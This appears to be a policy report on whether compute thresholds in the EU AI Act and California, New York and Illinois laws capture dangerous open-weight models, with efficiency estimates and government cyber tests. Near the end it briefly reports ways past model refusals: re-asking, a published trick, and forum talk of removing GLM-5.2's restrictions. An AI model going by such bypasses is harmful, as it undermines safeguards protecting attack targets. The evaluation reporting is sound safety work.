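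Congress could override state laws more securely. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of all three state laws. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, which would probably preserve Illinois' audit requirement if the federal law did not include one.

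The choice between these versions affects what states could require of small-model developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers above 10^26 operations. If it also barred states from adding duties for developers below that threshold, a state could not respond to a dangerous small model by requiring its developer to report incidents or publish test results. California's legislature could not then pass much of the further legislation it anticipated in SB 53. Under Trahan's proposal, a state might still be able to set a lower threshold.

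Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a freeze because the technology changes too quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel Keith reported on. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain while a Republican holds the presidency.

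### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | More than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates |
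| Derived models | The developer's later training counts; no distillation clause | The developer's later training counts; distillation clause repealed | The developer's later training counts; no distillation clause |
| Review | Yearly recommendations on the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, first due by 1 January 2029 |
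| Who can change the thresholds | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

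## How fast is the computation needed for a given capability falling?

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability is probably falling several-fold every year. Central estimates of the decline range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, most with wide margins of error. Developers can therefore build more capable models below a fixed threshold each year, but the size of the gain is uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

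Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Better training data also counts, so the name is slightly misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain comes from data.

### Estimates from published models

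Most estimates compare released models. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and test results, then work out how much less compute later models needed to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 per year. Epoch AI's interval, based on updated data, is much wider, at a factor of 1.5 to 64 per year. The paper's estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

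Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Models often master a benchmark within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

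capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same training recipe for all sizes within each family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much. Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year.

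This estimate depends heavily on k, which is based on only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The estimate also excludes distilled models.

That exclusion makes sense for measuring better methods, but a regulator needs to know how soon someone can reproduce a frontier capability by any means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates this catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs.

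MIRI's analysis measures capability by an average of ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median result across the levels is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, while an average weighted towards the levels with better data gives a factor of about 60. Aaron Scher, who wrote the analysis, put his overall estimate at a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

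The rates for individual levels run from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest comes from a line that starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but training methods can't have improved that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so outliers like these explain only part of the result.

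Scher's post also compares two of Alibaba's open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it costs more to run.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two lower figures. One is a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other is an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of running open models, though running costs are only indirect evidence about training.

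### Capability per parameter

The "densing law" concerns parameters rather than compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures a model's capability density, meaning its ability relative to its size, as the smallest number of parameters estimated to be enough for its performance, divided by the number it has. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a group at Tsinghua University fitted the law to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew about 12-fold a year.

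The training compute needed does not necessarily fall 12-fold as well. If a developer halves the number of parameters, doubles the number of training tokens and gets the same performance, density doubles but training compute is unchanged. Developers of small models have moved towards more training tokens per parameter, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B. The densing law is therefore better evidence of what people can run on a cheap computer than of what developers can train below a compute threshold.

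The law also doesn't seem to hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than 2, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have improved at reasoning but still store fewer facts than large ones. They may therefore take longer to become capable of dangerous tasks that depend on obscure facts, unless someone gives them a search engine or the right documents.

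### A fixed threshold after three years

EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needed 10^25 operations then would need 10^25 / r^3 three years later. That is a reduction by a factor of 27 if r is 3, and 216 if r is 6.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
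|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median catch-up rate | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 across score levels | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted catch-up rate | 60 times | 2 to 30,000 across score levels | 4.6 × 10^19 |

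If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about half the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. At Heim and Koessler's prices, this would cost about $260,000 instead of $7 million. If the compute falls sixfold each year, it would cost about $32,000, and the model would also be below the European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Likewise, matching a 2023 model trained at the US state laws' 10^26 threshold would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate or 4.6 × 10^23 at the faster one.

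These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, partly because errors in the annual rate compound. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 1 to 50 each year, the requirement after three years could be anywhere from 10^25 down to 8 × 10^19 operations. A single A100 chip at full speed could perform 8 × 10^19 operations in three days, and it is hard to believe that this would be enough to train a model as good as the best of 2023.

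The estimates also describe average test scores, not the particular skills that worry legislators. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data, so later models may look more efficient than they are. The estimates also depend on the capability level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look less important, because early models could also reach it with more compute. A very hard target makes better methods look responsible for almost all the progress. Nobody knows in advance how hard a given dangerous skill will be to reach, so the compute it requires may fall much faster or more slowly than the average.

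Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. The paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could therefore be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. But most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or reasoner, because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it.

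### Why small models may gain less

Controlled experiments suggest that the gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without certain improvements and measured the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combining them cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

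To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes using the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain came from two changes that save more at larger scale: the switch to transformers and a better split of compute between parameters and data.

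If this is right, the three-year calculation overstates the fall. It applies the same proportional saving of computation at 10^22 operations as at 10^25, but the saving may shrink as models get smaller. Developers also cannot repeat the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so they would need new improvements of similar size to keep up the historical rate.

But "small scale" in these experiments means far smaller than today's small open models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the training runs used at most about 10^18 operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took more than 700,000 times as many, which is beyond even the 10^23 operations to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. So their results don't show that models the size of Llama 3.1 8B have missed out on the gains. Epoch AI also questions extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and points out that the experiments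 did not test better data or post-training. Those are probably among the main reasons small open models have improved.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the language model company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor and unstable measure of risk. She calls the relationship between the two "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concludes that the thresholds as currently implemented will probably fail to reduce risk.

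Hooker argues that compute is a poor measure because many other things affect what a model can do. Removing duplicate or low-quality data can replace some of the compute, as can further training on instructions. Letting a model do more computation when it answers can change its risks without adding training compute. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so lawmakers have no basis for choosing one number over another. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use them.

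Compute is an unstable measure of capability because factors other than compute keep improving. Hooker shows that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model on a public leaderboard. This evidence is indirect, because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, beats the larger GPT-3 but used more compute to train. The efficiency estimates support her point about instability more directly.

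Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on her essay, adds that capability itself is an imperfect guide to risk, because risk also depends on how people use a model and what its developer has done to make it safer. It contrasts compute thresholds with medicine's birth-weight thresholds, where the link between weight and harm is direct and well established.

These objections are more serious for some uses of a threshold than for others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and concludes that compute thresholds should not determine whether a developer may go ahead with something risky. It still supports using them as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. The objections therefore matter most for the dangerous models that such a filter misses.

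### The frontier-only reply

Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains make it increasingly hard for a compute threshold to track a fixed capability, and they recommend that regulators stop trying. They propose instead a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would rise as frontier models use more compute. If that compute grows four- to five-fold a year, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 after three years. Tracking a fixed capability would lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 or less over the same period.

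Better methods need not make a compute threshold out of date if its purpose is to identify the leading models. Compute then only has to rank models of the same period roughly correctly, and better methods spread to large and small developers alike. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. To match the leading model while staying just below that threshold, a developer would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, that is a lead of about 15 months, which few developers are likely to have.

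The reply is weaker if efficiency improves very quickly, because a developer with even a short lead in methods then needs much less compute. Erben and colleagues assumed that compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they called the measurements highly uncertain. They accepted that thresholds might have to come down if efficiency grew faster instead. Compute growth of four- to five-fold a year is faster than the historical estimate of efficiency gains, 3 times a year, but slower than the newer estimates of 6 and 10 times.

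However, the reply does not address absolute danger. Suppose a frontier model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and three years later an 8-billion-parameter model can do the same. A frontier-only threshold correctly leaves out the second model, which is far from the frontier, but its help is just as dangerous unless defences have improved. Erben and colleagues give improved defences as one reason a threshold might rise. That improvement has to be shown separately for each danger, and ranking models by compute provides no evidence of it.

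They do not claim that the threshold solves this problem. They expect capabilities to spread to cheaper models and want regulators to respond mainly with other tools, lowering the threshold only as a "last resort", because a lower threshold would also cover many older models. They also point to the Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act, but a dangerous small model three years behind the frontier might not meet the standard for designation. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois provide no such power.

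A frontier threshold can provide warning. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new risks will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If tests reveal a dangerous capability in a model trained with 10^26 operations, governments have some time before anyone can reproduce it with the compute of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 139 times less. They would have about four and a half years if the compute needed fell by a constant factor of 3 a year, and about two years nine months if it fell by a factor of 6. At MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16 times a year, they would have about 21 months.

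## What can open models below the thresholds do now?

Open-weight models below the thresholds can now outperform GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, on standard tests of general ability. Some of them run on a single gaming graphics card. In the British government's tests of hacking skills, the best open models did about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Of the two open models in those tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is, on current estimates, just below the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and GLM-5.2's training compute is unknown.

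GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, is a useful reference because the EU threshold was meant to capture it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) 158.

Small models and large sparse models can both stay below the 10^25 threshold, but fewer people can run the large sparse ones, because a computer has to hold all of their parameters in memory, not only the active ones. When compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would need at least eleven of these cards at the same compression.

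The scores and most of the compute estimates in the tables below come from Epoch AI. A tilde marks estimates that Epoch AI rates as likely rather than confident. Most token counts are calculated from compute and active parameters, so they can include later training and may differ slightly from the developers' figures.

### Small models that fit on one graphics card

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 | ECI |
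|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.8 times under | 48 times under | 122.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 times under | 139 times under | 115.5 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 14 billion | 11 trillion | 9.3 × 10^23 | 11 times under | 108 times under | 131.2 |
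| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 times under | 43 times under | 131.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Almost certainly under | Almost certainly under | 144.9 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 scores five points above GPT-4, although Microsoft used about 1/23 as much compute to train it. The lead is uncertain because the two margins of error overlap. GPT-4's runs from 121.5 to 134, and Phi-4's from 128 to 135.8. Phi-4 is more clearly ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 121.8 and whose margin of error does not overlap Phi-4's.

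Small models have improved quickly without much more compute. Google's Gemma 2 27B scores below GPT-4. Gemma 3 27B, released nine months later, scores almost nine points higher than Gemma 2 27B, with the same number of parameters and about 10% more compute.

Llama 3.1 8B, however, scores about ten points below GPT-4. The table's compute figure for Llama is based on Meta's parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's higher estimate, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, is still about an eighth of the EU threshold.

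Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the best evidence that a recent small model can far surpass GPT-4. It scores 19 points higher than GPT-4 and slightly higher than Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's largest model in May 2025. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for the Qwen model, but with 3 billion active parameters it would have to train on about 556 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, 15 times the corpus Alibaba used for Qwen3. The score comes from the version Alibaba hosts, which may perform somewhat differently from a compressed copy on a home computer.

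### Large sparse models under 10^25

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 times under | 30 times under | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 times under | 33 times under | 140.6 |
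| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July version | July 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | ~4.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 times under | 21 times under | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | Unknown | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 times under | 20 times under | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 19 trillion | ~4.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 times under | 24 times under | 146.5 |
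| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30 trillion | ~5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 times under | 17 times under | 148.2 |

All six models score well above GPT-4. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 22 points above GPT-4 and less than two points below GPT-5. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4.

These models are getting closer to the EU threshold as developers train them on more data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on almost twice as many tokens as Kimi K2, with the same number of active parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

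DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is even closer to the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold, but has no ECI score for it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so DeepSeek could in good faith arrive at a figure on either side. Further training with 3 × 10^23 operations, less than half of what Llama 3.1 8B took, would also push the model over the threshold. The model is clearly below the US states' threshold of 10^26, with about a tenth of that compute.

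It is unknown whether some of the strongest open models of 2026 fall below the thresholds. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data from May, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.9, but Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for either.

### Weaker models above the thresholds

Many models above the thresholds are now less capable than models below them.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds crossed | ECI |
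|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ~2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 129.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | ~3.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | ~3.8 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 10^25 and 10^26 | 147.4 |

Phi-4 scores two points above Llama 3.1 405B, which took 41 times as much compute. The Act nevertheless presumes high-impact capabilities for Llama 3.1 405B but not for Phi-4. Kimi K2.5 scores nine points above xAI's Grok 3, although Grok 3 took 60 times as much compute, enough to exceed even the US state threshold.

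Most of these comparisons are between newer and older models, so they are mainly evidence against the idea that a fixed threshold marks a fixed level of capability. Compute still predicts how models rank well when the developer and training methods are the same. Meta released three Llama 3.1 models on the same day in July 2024, and their scores rise with size and compute, from 115.5 to 125.5 to 129.1.

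GPT-5 is an exception among leading models. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, OpenAI trained it with less than a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 3 six months earlier, yet it scores 11 points higher. By that estimate, GPT-5 also falls below 10^26, so the state laws would not count it as a frontier model. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for most of the closed models that led in 2026, so outsiders cannot check how well the 10^26 threshold identifies the current leaders.

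### How far open models trail the frontier

On general benchmarks, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Epoch AI estimated this by taking the leading open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finding the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

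This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the comparisons Epoch AI makes by resampling the benchmark results. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models.

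Other measures give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a different index of general ability. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the best closed models are improving quickly.

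Models that run on home computers are somewhat further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

These lags are all much shorter than the efficiency estimates of 21 months to four and a half years for reproducing a 10^26 FLOP model with the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B. A developer can train a large sparse model with more than ten times that compute and still be exempt from the EU's stricter duties.

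### Government tests of hacking skills

Two government bodies have tested how well open models carry out cyberattacks: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with closed models. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Eighteen required only a technical background, 25 required one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 three to ten years, and 8 more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

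At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The second test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps from first access to the final goal, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier for cyber skills. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these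 results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though a weaker model may fail at the same step every time.

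CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with newer closed models, with their developers' added safeguards switched off. The scores below are percentages. The first two tests cover hacking, the next two cover ordinary programming, and the last covers science.

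| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a known flaw) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
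| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 comes closest to the closed models on the science questions and is far behind them on ExploitBench. Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, was similarly uneven when UK AISI and CAISI tested it together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models but remained well behind the leading US models on ExploitBench. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for those models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20.

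CAISI also tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading US models.

### Which of the tested models are below a threshold

The legal position of these models is less clear than their test results.

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
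|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | ~4.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ~9.7 × 10^24 | Just below, within the margin of error | Below |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably below |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. If it uses about 3% of them for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, and Moonshot trained it on the same number of tokens as K2.5, training would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but far below the states' threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with 36 trillion tokens, K3 would have to use about 17% of its parameters for each token. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the state laws exempt even the largest open models.

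None of the models in these government tests would fit on a gaming graphics card, so the tests are little evidence of small models' cyber skills. If models that run on home computers still trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, one would match the general ability of Opus 4.6 between August 2026 and February 2027. But GLM-5.2's results show that general ability is a poor guide to hacking skill, so testing would be needed to find out whether that model also matched Opus 4.6 as an attacker.

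However, people can run a large open model on rented hardware. Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around the model's restrictions. The source was a consultant at a security company, and the report does not establish that anyone had used the model in a successful attack.

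### What safeguards and fine-tuning change

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and those of the tested models were already incomplete. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's cyber test, even when CAISI used a published trick for getting around refusals. But it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again.

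Fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove refusals, so a test of the released version may underestimate what an attacker could achieve. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and CAISI tested no versions with the built-in safeguards removed. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested them by deliberately training them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, it trained them on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave them a web browser. For cyberattacks, it trained them on hacking puzzles.

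Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the EU threshold, so the Act did not require this test.

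OpenAI's result is good evidence that gpt-oss was not especially dangerous when it came out, although the company was judging its own product. That evidence doesn't apply to later models. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost six ECI points above gpt-oss-120b with less training compute. Another developer might be less willing to run such a test or to publish a bad result.

There is less evidence on biology than on cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than other Chinese models it had tested. But CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities.

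### Reasons to doubt the scores

Training on public test questions can make open models look better than they are, and CAISI's results on two programming tests give some idea of how much. GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

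Contamination probably explains only part of this difference. PortBench requires a model to rewrite an entire program in another language, while the other test requires it to fix a single reported problem. Strong models also get similar scores near the top of an easier test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the same pattern, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to GLM-5.2.

Long tasks are another weakness. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a plan. Either would limit what an attacker could leave the model to do alone, but a skilled person could take over where it stalls.

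Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so Phi-4 may store far fewer than GPT-4 even though it scores higher on the index.

These doubts matter more for the small models' lead over GPT-4 than for the large models' lead. Phi-4's lead would disappear if contamination had added five points to its score, while Kimi K2.5's would disappear only if it had added 22. AISI's own tasks also suggest that the best open models are far beyond GPT-4's generation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could complete cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 even on tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

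### The defenders' head start

Some people argue that a lagging open model is less dangerous than the earlier frontier model it matches, because defenders have had time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for those with access to the best closed systems. If defenders use a new model to find and fix flaws in their software, fewer flaws will remain for an open model with the same skills to find later.

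Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser supports this argument. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, too late to exploit those bugs in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

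But a published fix can also help attackers, who can study the changed code to work out what the flaw was and then attack the many copies that have not been updated. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them.

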